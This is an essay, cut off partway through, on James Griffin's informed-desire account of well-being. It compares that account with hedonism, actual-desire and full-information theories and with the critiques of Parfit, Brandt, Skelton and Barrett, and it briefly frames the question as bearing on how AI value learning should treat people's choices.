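# James Griffin's informed-desire account of well-being and its bearing on AI value learning

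## Theories of well-being before Griffin, and why he found them wanting

James Griffin was a moral philosopher at Oxford. In *Well-Being: Its Meaning, Measurement, and Moral Importance* (1986), he argued that a person's life goes well for them to the extent that it fulfils their informed desires, meaning desires they form by appreciating the nature of what they want. He tried to keep desire central to well-being while answering the objection that people often want things that do them no good.

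Designers of AI systems now face a version of the same difficulty. In value learning, an AI system infers what people want or value from evidence instead of pursuing a hand-written goal. Much of that evidence is people's choices, so designers have to decide whether the system should aim at those choices or at what people would want if they understood their options better.

### What a theory of well-being has to explain

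Well-being, which philosophers also call prudential value, is how good a life is for the person who lives it. Being good for someone is different from other kinds of goodness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but is not good for the painting. Similarly, a gift to charity may be morally good, and good for the people who receive it, but whether giving it was good for the giver is a separate question. Theories of well-being are also about what is good for a person in itself, not what is useful only as a means. If money is good for someone only because it buys dinner, and dinner only because it gives pleasure, then the pleasure is what counts as part of their well-being.

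A theory of well-being should identify what is ultimately good for a person and explain why it is good for them. Two philosophers may agree that pleasure is good for a person but disagree about why, one holding that it is good because it is pleasant and the other because people want it. The subject matters most to utilitarians, who hold that morality requires only that we maximize total well-being, but almost any moral view needs some idea of what it is to help or harm someone.

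Parfit (1984) sorted theories of well-being into three families in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*. Most philosophers still use his division.

Hedonism is the view that only pleasant or unpleasant experience makes a life better or worse for the person. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, measured the value of an experience by its duration and intensity. Hedonism is appealing because pleasure seems good to nearly everyone, and it is hard to see how something could benefit a person who gets no enjoyment from it.

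On an actual-desire account, well-being is the fulfilment of the desires a person actually has. A desire is fulfilled if the desired thing happens, even if the person doesn't feel fulfilled or never finds out. In the 2016 survey *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, Heathwood traces much of the account's appeal to a thought expressed by the philosopher Peter Railton, that what is good for someone must have some connection with what that person would find attractive, at least if rational and aware.

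Economists had a more practical motive. A. C. Pigou, writing in 1920, still thought that welfare consisted of states of consciousness, but he wanted to measure it in money, and money could measure those states only indirectly, through desires. His successors dropped the states of consciousness and treated welfare as the satisfaction of preferences, which they could infer from people's choices and called revealed preferences. In *Contra el modelo del gusto*, the Spanish text of an essay published in English in 1991 as *Against the Taste Model*, Griffin explained why economists favoured actual desires. (The taste model is his name for the view that things are valuable because people desire them.) Actual desires suit empirical theories of behaviour, he wrote, and a policy of satisfying them avoids the charge of paternalism. He thought neither reason bore on what well-being is. Respecting a person's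 autonomy is different from caring about the quality of the person's life, and an economist who confuses them has not shown that people are better off when they get what they want.

On an objective list account, certain things are good for a person whether or not the person wants them. Parfit's sample list includes knowledge, rational activity, the development of one's abilities, being a good parent and the awareness of true beauty, with deception, betrayal and the loss of liberty among the bad things. People hold such views because they seem to get the order of explanation right. People do not want to be deceived because deception is bad for them, whereas on a desire account it is bad for them because they do not want it. Critics usually object that list accounts are elitist, since a list may count things as good for people who neither want nor enjoy them. Defenders can put autonomy on the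 list, and can also reply that something's being good for people does not by itself justify forcing it on them.

### The case against hedonism

One long-standing difficulty for hedonism is saying what pleasures have in common. Bentham tended to treat pleasure as a kind of sensation. Parfit compares the pleasure of drinking when very thirsty with the pleasures of music, of working out a hard problem, of a tragic play and of knowing that one's child is happy, and finds no quality that they share. Griffin made the same complaint in *Happiness* (1998), his entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where he said that no single feeling is common to all the things that make a life go well. A hedonist can answer by defining pleasures as experiences that people want while they are having them, a position that Parfit calls preference-hedonism. This gives pleasures something in common, but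 defining them by desire concedes a good deal to the rival desire theory.

Griffin used the example of the dying Freud against the simpler kind of hedonism. Parfit credited him with it in 1984, two years before Griffin's book appeared. Near the end of his life, Freud refused pain-killing drugs because he preferred thinking in torment to being euphoric and confused. Biographical accounts agree on the essentials. Psychotherapy Networker's *Life, Death, and a Good Cigar* reports that he refused anything stronger than aspirin and quotes him as saying, "I prefer to think in torment than not to be able to think clearly." Time's *Freud and Death*, which draws on Freud's doctor, Schur, also reports that he opposed drugs that might cloud his mind. If euphoria was the more pleasant state and his life still went better with a clear head, then pleasantness is not all that counts for well-being.

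The example doesn't rule out preference hedonism, though, because Freud was choosing between two states of his own mind. A preference hedonist can say that thinking in torment was the better experience for him because he preferred it.

Robert Nozick's experience machine, from 1974, rules out that solution. The machine gives people any experiences they like, such as writing a great novel or bringing about world peace. It never breaks down, and those inside do not know that they are inside. Nozick thought it would be unwise to plug in for life, because people want to do certain things and to be a certain way, and the machine supplies only the experience of these. In his 1998 entry, Griffin wrote that many people would say they want to accomplish something, such as writing a novel or finding a cure for AIDS, and that the impression of accomplishing it is no substitute. Many would also say that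 they want simply to be in touch with reality, even if that means less agreeable experience.

That preference for a bitter truth over a comfortable delusion counts against hedonism in ordinary life too. Parfit imagines a person who strongly wants other people not to deceive him and who wrongly believes that they don't. Because the deception doesn't make his experience any worse, a preference-hedonist has to conclude that it isn't bad for him, which most people find hard to believe.

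Hedonists reply that people who chase pleasure directly tend to miss it, so those who care about novels and friends for their own sake probably end up with more of it. Revulsion at the machine may then come from a habit of mind that is normally useful but not in this artificial case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the matter as a stand-off and warns against dismissing hedonism after a quick look at the thought experiment. That seems fair, and Griffin himself reported only what "many" would answer. The example is stronger as evidence about desire. People want things that lie outside their own experience, and the would-be novelist on the machine never writes the novel she wanted to write. That can count as a loss on a desire account, which is one reason philosophers moved to such accounts from hedonism.

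### Getting what one wants and being worse off

Actual desires can diverge from what is good for a person in several ways, and a repair that works for one may do nothing for another. The simplest is ignorance, as when Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, describes a thirsty man who wants to drink from a river without knowing that it is polluted. In another of his cases, a man knows he needs to go to the dentist and still doesn't want to. The Stanford entry describes an orphan who has trained as a monk from the earliest age and can now either stay or work outside the monastery as a cook or a gardener. He chooses to stay, but he has no conception of the other two lives, so his choice is weak evidence that staying is best for him. The same entry describes an angry boy who holds a gun to his own head and wants to pull the trigger to get back at his mother for forbidding him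 to go to a nightclub.

Parfit's example of the addict is odder because nobody in it lacks information. Someone offers to inject you with a drug that will make you wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. Supplies are ample, and the injections are neither pleasant nor painful. Few people would accept. But if well-being is the sum of your fulfilled desires, each weighted by its strength, accepting would make you much better off, because you would have a powerful desire every morning and the means to satisfy it.

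In *Well-Being* (1986, p. 10), Griffin called the objection to the actual-desire account "overwhelming". He had not changed his mind by 1991, when he wrote in *Against the Taste Model* that one of the disheartening facts of life is that people can get what they want and be no better off than before, and perhaps worse off. Heathwood quotes the word "overwhelming" and disagrees, arguing that satisfying an ill-informed desire is bad for a person only because of its consequences.

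### From Sidgwick to Brandt

The standard repair is idealization, which means replacing a person's actual desires with those the person would have under improved conditions. Henry Sidgwick worked out an early version in *The Methods of Ethics* (later writers cite the 1907 edition). He was troubled by prizes that turn to "dust and ashes in the eating", things that people want intensely until they have them. He suggested that a person's good might be what the person would desire given "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual," of having it. The forecast has to be emotional because someone may know that a promotion will bore them and still want it. Sidgwick had in mind something closer to feeling the boredom in advance.

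Sidgwick also saw the formula's theoretical attraction. It is an ideal, since people do not always desire what they would desire with perfect foresight, but it concerns only facts, actual or hypothetical, and contains no judgement of value. Someone could in principle use it to say what is good for a person without first deciding what is worth wanting. Parfit remarks that people who quote the formula seldom notice that Sidgwick went on to reject it. Sidgwick's considered view was that a person's good is what the person would desire if their desires were in harmony with reason, and he thought we have good reason to want some things and good reason not to want others. This brings the judgement of value back in. Griffin's encyclopaedia entry rightly credits Sidgwick with the informed-desire idea, though Sidgwick did not ultimately accept it.

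John Rawls revived the discarded version in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). For Rawls, a person's good depends on the most rational long-term plan of life, which is the plan the person would choose after careful reflection, knowing all the relevant facts and what it would be like to carry out each plan. The best plan is the one that does most for the person's "more fundamental desires". Considering a whole life rather than single desires can discount a desire that would survive full information. Parfit's addict, asked about life as a whole, would prefer not to be an addict, and on a view like Rawls's that preference outweighs every morning's desire for the drug combined.

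Rawls describes people learning the general features of their desires, discovering what they really want and estimating how strong their desires are. Griffin took this to mean that, for Rawls, reflection sorts and ranks desires that a person already has from their nature and history. Rawls rejected that picture for moral values but kept it for prudential ones. Griffin traced this combination to Kant and thought it typical of philosophy in his day.

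The plainest version came from the American philosopher Richard Brandt in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). Brandt defined a desire as rational if it survives when the person has the relevant facts vividly in mind and makes no logical error. He called this process "cognitive psychotherapy" and insisted that it be value-free, so a desire cannot be rejected because its object is judged worthless. Adding the claim that satisfying rational desires is what benefits a person gives a full-information account, in which a person's good is what they would want for themselves if they knew all the relevant facts and reasoned without error.

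### Why surviving the facts is not enough

The test deals well with the polluted river, since hardly anyone who knew about the pollution would still want to drink the water. Griffin's objection concerns the desires that pass the test. He set it out at length in the 1991 essay and briefly in the 1998 entry, both of which came after the book.

Griffin says that to be rational in Brandt's sense, a person only has to register a fact and need not appreciate it in any larger sense. A desire may then survive only because it took deep root in early childhood. Since the person didn't acquire it by learning something, learning more won't change it. The desire still passes Brandt's test, and satisfying it counts as being in the person's interest.

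Griffin's first case is a man who always wants to be the centre of attention. Other people have told him that this offends them and starts quarrels, and he doesn't deny it. He makes no mistake in logic and has spent fifteen years in psychoanalysis contemplating these facts, yet the craving persists. Griffin allows that giving in to it may spare the man some frustration, but finds it hard to accept that it necessarily makes his life better. Brandt could say of most stubborn desires that the person has not yet taken in the facts vividly enough, but that is hard to say of someone who has contemplated them for fifteen years.

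A defender might still say that this man gets some pleasure from attention, but that is harder to say of Rawls's grass-counter, whose aim in life is to count the blades of grass in parks and well-trimmed lawns. In Griffin's retelling, the man accepts that nobody is interested in the totals, that the information is useless, that the work is terribly dull, and that he could spend his time more enjoyably. He makes no logical error and still wants to count, so his desire, too, is rational by Brandt's definition. The one remaining benefit is that counting keeps away the anxiety that frustrating an obsession can cause. But everyone already agrees that anxiety is bad, so Griffin does not treat relief from it as evidence that counting grass is good. He could not see how fulfilling the desire, in itself, improves the man's life.

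Parfit made the example harsher by supposing that the man has a talent for applied mathematics and knows he could achieve great and useful results if he gave up counting blades of grass. He also imagined someone who, knowing all the alternatives, would most like to spend his life causing other people as much pain as he can without being detected. On a full-information account, that life must be the best one for him.

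Some philosophers accept these results. They say that if the grass-counter really is informed and not neurotic, then counting grass is the best life for him. It is difficult to argue anyone out of this position, and Griffin's two cases will persuade only readers who share his reaction to them. Others hope that nobody with complete and vivid information would want to count grass. Heathwood sees no reason why information must always have that effect, and mentions a suspicion that those who expect it to are quietly assuming that idealization removes desires for things it is not good to get. Anyone who assumes this is relying on a standard of good independent of desire, and so has abandoned the desire theory. Parfit thought it was also inadequate to reply that informed grass-counters do not exist, because a theorist who agrees that an imaginary one would be wrong about his own good has already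 given up the claim that informed preference determines what is good for someone.

Griffin concluded that a desire counts as "informed" only if the person forms it with a proper appreciation of the nature of its object, which is a stricter requirement than that the desire survive learning the facts. He acknowledged that, on this standard, the nature of the object matters much more and the mere occurrence of the desire much less.

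## Griffin's account of 1986: desires shaped by appreciating their objects

In *Well-Being*, Griffin had already put this stricter requirement into the definition. On page 14 he describes an informed desire as one "formed by appreciation of the nature of its object", and he claims that a person's life goes well to the extent that it fulfils such desires. Brandt checks which of a person's existing desires survive exposure to the facts, while Griffin looks at how the person formed the desire. The grass-counter's desire survives everything anyone can tell him about grass, but he did not form it by appreciating anything about the number of blades.

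To complete the account, Griffin has to say what appreciation involves and when a desire counts as fulfilled. Since nobody gets everything they want, he also has to say when one informed desire matters more than another.

### What counts as informed

Anthony Skelton's encyclopaedia entry on Griffin's ethics, *GRIFFIN, James Patrick (1933- )* (2011), lists the conditions from page 13 of the book. The person must make no logical errors, know the relevant facts, and have "insight and subtle, perspicuous concepts". The first two conditions resemble Brandt's, but Griffin, unlike Brandt, does not insist that the person know all the relevant facts.

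Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, uses that exception to distinguish two kinds of theory. He calls preferences informed if people can form them from accurate information and careful judgement about their options. He calls them ideal if people would have them only with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. He classifies Griffin's account as an informed-preference theory, the kind he defends.

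Complete information might change a person too much, which is one reason not to require it. In *The Missing Desires Objection to Hybrid Theories of Well-Being*, the philosopher William Lauinger imagines an open and trusting man who is about to learn everything, including that his wife has been having an affair for years with his lifelong best friend. Once fully informed, he may become guarded and suspicious, and may then want things that don't suit the trusting man he was. Griffin's definition partly avoids this problem because it requires an understanding only of the object of each desire. The affair bears on the man's desire to stay married but not on his desire to learn the cello, so he can be informed about the cello without knowing about the affair.

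This looser standard leaves it unclear how much a person has to know. Fumagalli does not see that as a defect, since being informed comes in degrees and the amount of knowledge required can reasonably vary with the person and the choice. Choosing a holiday takes less knowledge than deciding whether to have children. That seems right, but two people applying the account could still require different amounts of knowledge and disagree about whether a particular desire counts as informed.

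Griffin differs most clearly from Brandt in requiring insight and adequate concepts. The best illustration is in the 1991 essay, where Griffin describes an easy-going person who has never thought of doing anything in particular with life. This person then meets someone whose accomplishments make their life look satisfying in a way the easy-going person's is not. The easy-going person feels the attraction but can't yet say what is attractive. It can't be achievement as such, because swallowing more goldfish than anyone else is an achievement and gives no weight to a life. It can't be the thrill of winning, which is only a kind of enjoyment. Exercising one's skills usually satisfies people, but that isn't quite it either. By working through such contrasts, the person arrives at a concept of accomplishment as the kind of achievement that gives a life substance, so that it has not been wasted.

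More facts would not have had the same effect. Someone could know every fact about a goldfish-swallowing record and the discovery of a vaccine, reason without error, and still put both in the same category, "success". Griffin would say that this person does not yet understand what there is to want.

### When a desire is fulfilled

On page 14 of the book, Griffin treats a desire as fulfilled when what the person desires comes about. The person need not know about it or feel anything. A scientist who wants her treatment to work gets what she wants if it works, even if she dies before the results arrive. Fumagalli understands satisfaction in the same way, and notes that people may enjoy learning that they got what they preferred, but that the theory does not depend on this enjoyment.

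Griffin therefore disagrees with Sidgwick, who thought that nothing could improve a person's life without entering their consciousness. In his entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Griffin later called this the "experience requirement" and gave examples of desires that conflict with it, such as wanting posthumous fame or a good reputation among people one will never know about.

On Griffin's account, people have to understand what they want for the desire to count, but they don't have to find out whether they got it. Dropping the experience requirement lets Griffin agree with the would-be novelist who refuses the experience machine. It also leaves him with the scope problem, which is that people want many things whose fulfilment does not seem to affect their own lives.

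### Why a stronger desire is not a more intense one

In the 1991 essay, Griffin argues that the relevant strength of a desire can't be its felt intensity, which is what people usually mean by a strong desire. In his example, two people would like the last piece of cake. One wants it passionately, while the other, who was brought up strictly to show restraint, says only that he might like it too. Both may be describing their feelings accurately, but no one could tell from this which of them would be better off with the cake. Griffin says that how intensely people feel their desires depends largely on their education and has no reliable connection with how well off they end up.

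Economists and psychologists might prefer to count a desire as stronger if it wins out over competing desires and produces action. Griffin finds no reliable connection between strength in this sense and well-being either. For example, people who keep putting off the dentist act on their stronger desire each time, but it does them no good.

Griffin uses "strength" to mean rank. One desire is stronger than another if it stands higher in "an ordering that reflects appreciation of the nature of the objects of desire" (p. 15). A desire's rank can differ widely from its intensity, as Freud's last illness shows. His wish for the pain to stop may well have felt more urgent than his wish to think clearly. But if Freud understood both and still put clear thought first, then clear thought was his stronger desire in Griffin's sense.

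The same definition resolves Parfit's case of the addict. On Griffin's account, the overwhelming strength of the morning desire for the drug gives it no weight. The desire probably doesn't qualify as informed anyway, because it came from the previous dose rather than from appreciating anything about the next one.

Griffin thinks people can rank things in this way as long as they can judge one thing to be worth more to a life than another, less, or about the same. The things need not all contain different amounts of a common ingredient, such as pleasure. He also thinks these judgements can cover several people at once. For example, one informed person might want something very much, almost anyone else who understood it would want it as much, and a depressed person who wants little of anything might want it less. "Very much" and "less" here are positions on one human scale, not just rankings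 among each person's own desires.

This demanding notion of strength departs from that of the economists, who could hope to infer intensity or motivational force from behaviour. Rank depends on what the objects of desire are like and how well someone has understood them, so an observer can't establish rank by watching what people choose.

### The goods that informed people want

Skelton calls the account formal because it analyses what it is for a life to go well without identifying the things that make it go well. Griffin then adds a substantive claim on pages 67 and 68, where he lists what he thinks people would want once informed: accomplishment, the components of human existence, understanding, enjoyment and deep personal relations.

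Griffin uses the awkward phrase "components of human existence" for what a person needs to live as an agent at all. In the book it covers autonomy, liberty and the basic capabilities needed to act, and in the 1991 version of the list he adds a minimum of material provision. In that version, he takes understanding to mean understanding of at least basic personal and metaphysical questions. Enjoyment is just one entry on the list, and he denies that the others are valuable only because they lead to it.

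Either the definition or the list could be wrong without the other being wrong. For example, someone could accept that well-being is the fulfilment of informed desires but argue that informed people would not care much about metaphysics. The list would then need revising, but the definition would not. Griffin told readers of the essay that it did not matter if they disagreed with his list, since he had not tried to argue for each entry.

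Griffin's main objection to objective list accounts was that they neglect individual differences. As he saw them, such accounts hold that the best life is the one with the greatest sum of objective goods, whatever the person's tastes and capacities. In his lecture *The Status of Well-Being*, the Harvard philosopher T. M. Scanlon (1996) reads pages 54 and 55 of Griffin's book as arguing that list accounts seem to prescribe the same goods for everyone, and that an informed-desire account is better because it is more flexible.

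Griffin gets this flexibility by letting the balance of goods vary between people. According to Skelton, a person's desires, capacities and skills determine how much of each good belongs in that person's life. Some people enjoy things more than others do, and some have a talent that makes a particular kind of accomplishment possible. Griffin later gives the example of wine. To find out whether you get more from a bottle than I do, we need to know whether your palate is more discriminating than mine, whether this wine rewards a discriminating palate, and how much each of us can enjoy anything, but we don't need a theory of the good life.

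Griffin goes further with autonomy. He says it is valuable to everyone, but that being autonomous might make a particular person so anxious that it would be best for that person not to be (p. 58). He does limit this variation, denying that the best life could consist of just one or two of the goods, however much of them it held (p. 35).

### One person under four theories

The differences from the older theories are easiest to see in someone who doesn't care about one of the goods. Suppose a gifted botanist has a private income and spends her days pleasantly in her garden and with her friends. A former colleague asks her to finish a survey of alpine plants that they began together. Nobody else could complete it, and it would be useful for generations. She is able to do the work, though she would enjoy it slightly less than gardening. But she doesn't care about having accomplished something,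 and she wouldn't regret refusing. Would finishing the survey make her life go better for her?

A hedonist says no, because only the pleasantness of her experience counts, and the survey would make it slightly less pleasant. An actual-desire theorist also says no, because she has no desire that the finished survey would fulfil and she wants the time for her garden. If the fieldwork turned out to be delightful, the hedonist would change the verdict, but the desire theorist would do so only if she came to want it.

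Brandt would want her first to consider the facts and picture vividly how other botanists would use the survey, what finishing it would be like, and how people feel late in life when they have let such chances go. If this makes her want to finish, then finishing is in her interest. If she takes it all in, reasons faultlessly and still has no desire to finish, Brandt has no grounds for saying that she has missed anything, because his test is value-free. He too would say that finishing is not in her interest.

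Griffin thinks she has missed something. On page 29 he says that accomplishment is valuable for everyone and that "anyone who fails to recognize it as valuable lacks understanding". The survey would therefore add a good that her life now lacks. Whether she would be better off on balance depends on how that good ranks against the enjoyment and time with friends she would give up. Because these losses are small, she presumably would be better off.

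If the responsibility would make her ill with worry, all four theories, including Griffin's, can imply that she should stay in her garden. Griffin accepts in the 1991 essay that ambition makes a few people so anxious that accomplishment is not worth it for them. But he thinks she is still giving up something valuable to avoid something worse, while on the other three theories she may be giving up nothing.

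### Whether the account is flexible enough

Skelton argues that someone like the botanist shows Griffin's account to have the same fault Griffin found in objective lists. On Griffin's account, individual differences help determine how much accomplishment belongs in a person's life but not whether accomplishment is on the list, and anyone who would leave it off is mistaken. Skelton thinks this is too insensitive to how people differ. He also finds it arbitrary to let the differences affect how much accomplishment a person should have but not whether it is on the list.

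The objection is more serious because a list account can allow a lot of variation. Lauinger points out that a list fixes only the general goods, and that what provides them can differ from person to person. For a baby, accomplishment includes learning to walk. Scanlon similarly argues that any list that includes pleasure already allows for people enjoying different things. If this is right, Griffin's advantage over list accounts must come from some further kind of variation, and Skelton doubts that he has one.

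Griffin has a good answer to the charge of arbitrariness. Anxiety is bad for anyone, and autonomy causes the very anxious person so much of it that it outweighs the good of autonomy, which he still has reason to value. The botanist's indifference to accomplishment, by contrast, doesn't make accomplishment harmful to her or put it out of her reach. Taking accomplishment off her list would mean letting the mere absence of a desire determine what is valuable for her, and Griffin rejected the actual-desire account because he did not think mere desires could determine that.

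Griffin also has a reason for keeping one list for everybody. In the 1991 essay, he imagines wanting to walk home without stepping on a line in the pavement. The desire alone does not let him see the walk as valuable. He can see it that way if it amuses him or relieves boredom, because anyone can recognize these as good in a human life. If he is right that all prudential value has to be intelligible in this general way, then people do not need different lists, however much they differ in what they pursue.

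Someone can also see value in accomplishment without being moved by it. Scanlon observes that nobody can pursue every worthwhile end and that much of life consists in choosing among them. The botanist might agree that the survey is worth doing but have chosen to pursue other things. Griffin's remark about lacking understanding would then not apply to her, since he does not require everyone to aim at accomplishment.

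The remaining case is a person who has the concept of accomplishment and knows the facts about it but still sees nothing in it. Griffin holds that seeing something as important already involves some desire for it, so he must treat complete indifference as a sign of poor understanding. Griffin's own example of a depressive person makes this hard to accept in every case, because someone who wants little of anything may understand perfectly well what accomplishment is. And if a person's indifference is the only evidence that they have misunderstood, then saying they misunderstood does very little to explain the indifference.

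Lauinger describes a widely shared intuition that nothing can be part of a person's well-being without some positive connection to that person's psychology. He argues that when people call something good for you whether you like it or not, they usually mean that it is a means to something you do want, as medicine is to health. He classes the account on pages 26 to 34 of Griffin's book as a hybrid theory, on which a thing benefits people only if it has objective value and they have a favourable attitude towards it. If the botanist must actually have that attitude, the survey does not benefit her, contrary to what Griffin says on page 29. If it is enough that she would have the attitude with better understanding, Griffin can still say that the survey benefits her, but he needs some basis other than her present desires for saying what better understanding would lead her to want.

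## Objections and Griffin's change of view after 1986

Griffin's definition mentions both desire and appreciation, but appreciation seems to matter more. It is why the grass-counter's desire does not count and Freud's wish for a clear head ranks above his wish for relief. If informed people want accomplishment because they see what is good about it, it was presumably good before they wanted it. A critic can fairly ask why a theory of well-being should mention desire at all.

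Griffin's 1986 book gives two different answers to whether value or desire comes first. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, takes page 27 to mean that desires are subordinate to what is good, because it is reasonable to desire only what is valuable. This view requires an independent idea of the good, and Shemmer thinks that philosophers since Hobbes turned to desire because they despaired of finding one. Eleven pages later, Griffin sided with desire. *Griffin. How the concept of well-being is introduced* (2006), a blogger's notes on the book, quotes his discussion of the interest theory, on which a thing has value because someone desires it or takes an interest in it. Griffin thought this plausible only for prudential value. Even there he worried that it "does not make value prior to desire", and that people sometimes seem to value their ends more or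 less than their informed desires would suggest. He nevertheless concluded that the restricted theory "seems to me right", though five years later he was arguing against a very similar view.

### Pears and accomplishment

In his 1991 essay *Against the Taste Model*, Griffin contrasts two views of how desire and value are related. On the taste model, a thing is "valuable because desired", meaning that creatures with our biology and psychology come to desire certain objects, which gain value as a result. On the perception model, a thing is "desired because valuable", and people form a desire for it after judging it worth having.

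Griffin attributes the taste model to Hume, who applied it to aesthetic, moral and prudential values because he thought reason could inform people but never motivate them. Economists also use it when they start from a ranking that reflects a person's tastes and define the best option as the one ranked highest.

The taste model fits some cases quite well. Suppose someone likes apples and pears but prefers pears. They like pears more, and liking them more is closely tied to wanting them more. It isn't plausible that they want pears more because they have detected more of some valuable quality in them. Someone who prefers apples has not misunderstood anything. In this case, desire mostly explains value, rather than the other way around.

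By contrast, liking hardly matters with accomplishment, and Griffin thinks that anyone who sees no value in it has missed something. He still doesn't adopt the perception model, on which people notice certain neutral features of an accomplished life and then start to want one, because he doesn't think the features are neutral. He doubts that purely descriptive terms could pick out the kind of achievement that gives a life substance. In his view, someone who recognizes this kind of achievement already sees it as important, and so desires it to some extent.

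Griffin replied to the critic that desire is part of understanding what is valuable. He thought Hume was wrong to separate desire from understanding, and that in many cases neither comes first. He was inclined towards a position between the models, but argued only for the weaker conclusion that the taste model fails.

A follower of Hume can agree that people's tastes need improving and still hold that values come from tastes. Simon Blackburn, borrowing from Hume, imagined a young man who prefers Ovid's love poetry and an older man who prefers the wisdom of Tacitus. Each improves his sensibility by taking the other's seriously, until both writers seem equally good. Griffin replied that Blackburn had described a change without explaining why it was an improvement. Pleasure-seekers who meet someone absorbed in questions about God and free will may be unmoved, or may be moved in different ways.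 To say which response is better, we have to say which one fits the nature of what they are responding to, and Griffin thinks that in the case of accomplishment, doing so already requires evaluative language.

Peter Railton later suggested a way to explain such mistakes while still basing value on desire. According to a Times Higher Education review of essays in Griffin's honour, Railton ties standards of value to the typical desires of the people who use them. By gourmets' standards, an omelette is better than crisps, and anyone who denies this is mistaken by those standards. The reviewer found this account much more attractive. But it makes the mistake relative to a group's standards, whereas Griffin held that accomplishment is valuable for everyone. The reviewer also doubted Griffin's claim, remarking that people without a sense of purpose are unlikely to become well-known moral philosophers,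 but that this hardly shows their lives are going badly.

### Comparing Socrates with the Fool

Griffin wrote the essay for a book on interpersonal comparisons, which are judgements about whether one person is better off than another. John Harsanyi, Kenneth Arrow, Amartya Sen and others had tried to base these comparisons on the preferences of a single judge. Griffin gives the example of Socrates, who struggles to understand things and often fails, and a Fool who enjoys life from day to day. The judge imagines being in each position, with that person's outlook, and asks which is preferable.

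A judge with Socratic tastes will prefer the life of Socrates, and a judge with foolish tastes will prefer the life of the Fool. To be impartial, the judge has to set aside personal tastes, feelings and moral views. But on the taste model, those are what preferences express, so the judge is left with only empirical knowledge about human nature and the two people, which gives no basis for preferring either life.

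Harsanyi thought the judge's preference could still be used. He supposed that the same general causes shape everyone's desires, so anyone with Socrates's biology and history would want what Socrates wants. All judges who knew enough would then assign the same utility to being Socrates. Griffin grants the causal claim for the sake of argument, but says it supports only a psychological judgement about how strong Socrates's desires are. That judgement no longer involves the judge's own preference, and the strength of a person's actual desires is a poor guide to how well off they are.

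In Griffin's own account, a person comparing two individuals' lives decides how desirable each life is by using the list of goods, causal knowledge of human beings, and facts about the two individuals. The comparison therefore depends on judgements of value, which economists had hoped to avoid. Griffin accepted this drawback for judgements about individuals but was more cautious about politics. He wrote that a parent can know what would make a particular child's life better, but a government cannot know this about every citizen and should mostly compare people by things they all regard as valuable.

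### Desires that reach too far

An informed desire may have nothing to do with the life of the person who has it. On page 17 of *Well-Being*, Griffin complained that desires "spread themselves so widely over the world" that many of their objects could not plausibly affect one's own well-being. Barrett (2025), in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, quotes this remark and discusses Parfit's example of a stranger with a serious illness. You meet the stranger once and strongly want them to recover, and they do, but you never hear about it. It's hard to believe that their recovery makes your life go better.

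Requiring desires to be informed does not solve the scope problem, which Barrett distinguishes from the problem of worthless desires, such as wanting to have exactly 92 friends. Griffin can reject that desire because there is nothing in the number to appreciate. But wanting a stranger to recover from an illness is sensible, and someone who understood the illness better might want the recovery more.

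By the 1990s Griffin was giving the list of goods a larger role, which made a different solution available to him. Griffin (1996) returned to the two models in *Value Judgement*, in a chapter that also sets out "a general profile of prudential values". *Practical, modest morality*, a Times Higher Education review of the book, reports that he counted beliefs about prudential values among the most reliable beliefs people have, and used them to constrain the rest of ethics. One such argument starts from what pain is like. The fact that pain hurts supports a norm of avoiding it, which in turn supports a moral norm against cruelty. Griffin had also lost confidence in adding up well-being to decide what to do. Skelton notes that he now thought people could not calculate utility even to a reliable degree of probability.

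In his 1998 entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Griffin applied the list to the scope problem. He wrote that any moderately decent person wants people in the twenty-fifth century to flourish, but their flourishing won't retroactively improve the life of someone alive today. Sidgwick's experience requirement would exclude this desire, but Griffin had already rejected that requirement. He suggested that only instances of the goods on the list improve a life. The flourishing of future people is not an instance of any of these goods, so it does not improve the lives of people who want it now.

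The list can also deal with nearby cases. Suppose an agronomist spends her career building a seed store that feeds people in the twenty-fifth century. Her success could count as an accomplishment and so improve her life, while someone who merely wished those people well would gain nothing from their being fed.

But the list doesn't explain much by itself. Anyone compiling it includes whatever makes a life better, so they must already have decided that the happiness of distant strangers does not make their own lives better. Desire also matters much less than in Griffin's 1986 account. The well-wisher and the agronomist may have equally informed desires, and the list determines which of them benefits.

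Barrett's solution keeps desire central, but fulfilling a desire benefits you only if you wanted the thing for your own sake. A father may want his daughter to win an award for her sake or for his own, and the object and strength of his desire may be the same in both cases. Barrett concludes that a desire also has a target, the person for whose sake it is held, and treats this as a basic psychological fact that needs no further analysis. Someone who liked Griffin's original account could adopt this by counting only the informed desires that people have for their own sake.

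That would exclude the ordinary wish for people in the twenty-fifth century to flourish. The agronomist is a harder case. If she wants her seeds to survive purely for the sake of the people who will eat them, Barrett's view implies that fulfilling this desire does not make her better off. Barrett allows for mixed motives, so most real agronomists would gain something. Still, it seems odd that the most selfless agronomist would gain the least from the same achievement, and Griffin's list gives the more believable answer here.

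Lukas (2010), in *Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires*, accepts that every satisfied desire is good for the person who has it. His examples include wanting the number of atoms in the universe to be prime and wanting Napoleon's favourite colour to have been blue. He says the person benefits from the combination of wanting something to be true and its being true. He thinks the wide reach of desire also makes the theory attractive. Joel Feinberg's character Judy spends thirty years building an institution that collapses a month before her death, and her friends hide the news from her. Many people think the collapse makes her life worse, and a desire theorist can easily explain why. But Griffin can explain it too, by saying that she failed to accomplish what she set out to do, and he doesn't have to accept that a prime number of atoms would benefit someone who wanted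 it.

### How much an informed person would have to know

While Griffin was revising his view, other philosophers were attacking full-information accounts. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called the approach "unworkable". He starts from the premise that your informed self must know what living each of your possible lives would be like in order to judge which would be best for you.

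*Against utilitarianism*, a post by the writer Gwern on the forum LessWrong that outlines Sobel's argument, describes two ways the informed self might get this knowledge. It might live the lives one after another and remember them all. But a sheltered village life is a different experience for someone who remembers living in five cities, so this self would never learn what that life is like for an ordinary villager. Or it might forget each life before starting the next, but it would then have a series of verdicts from different points of view, which might conflict.

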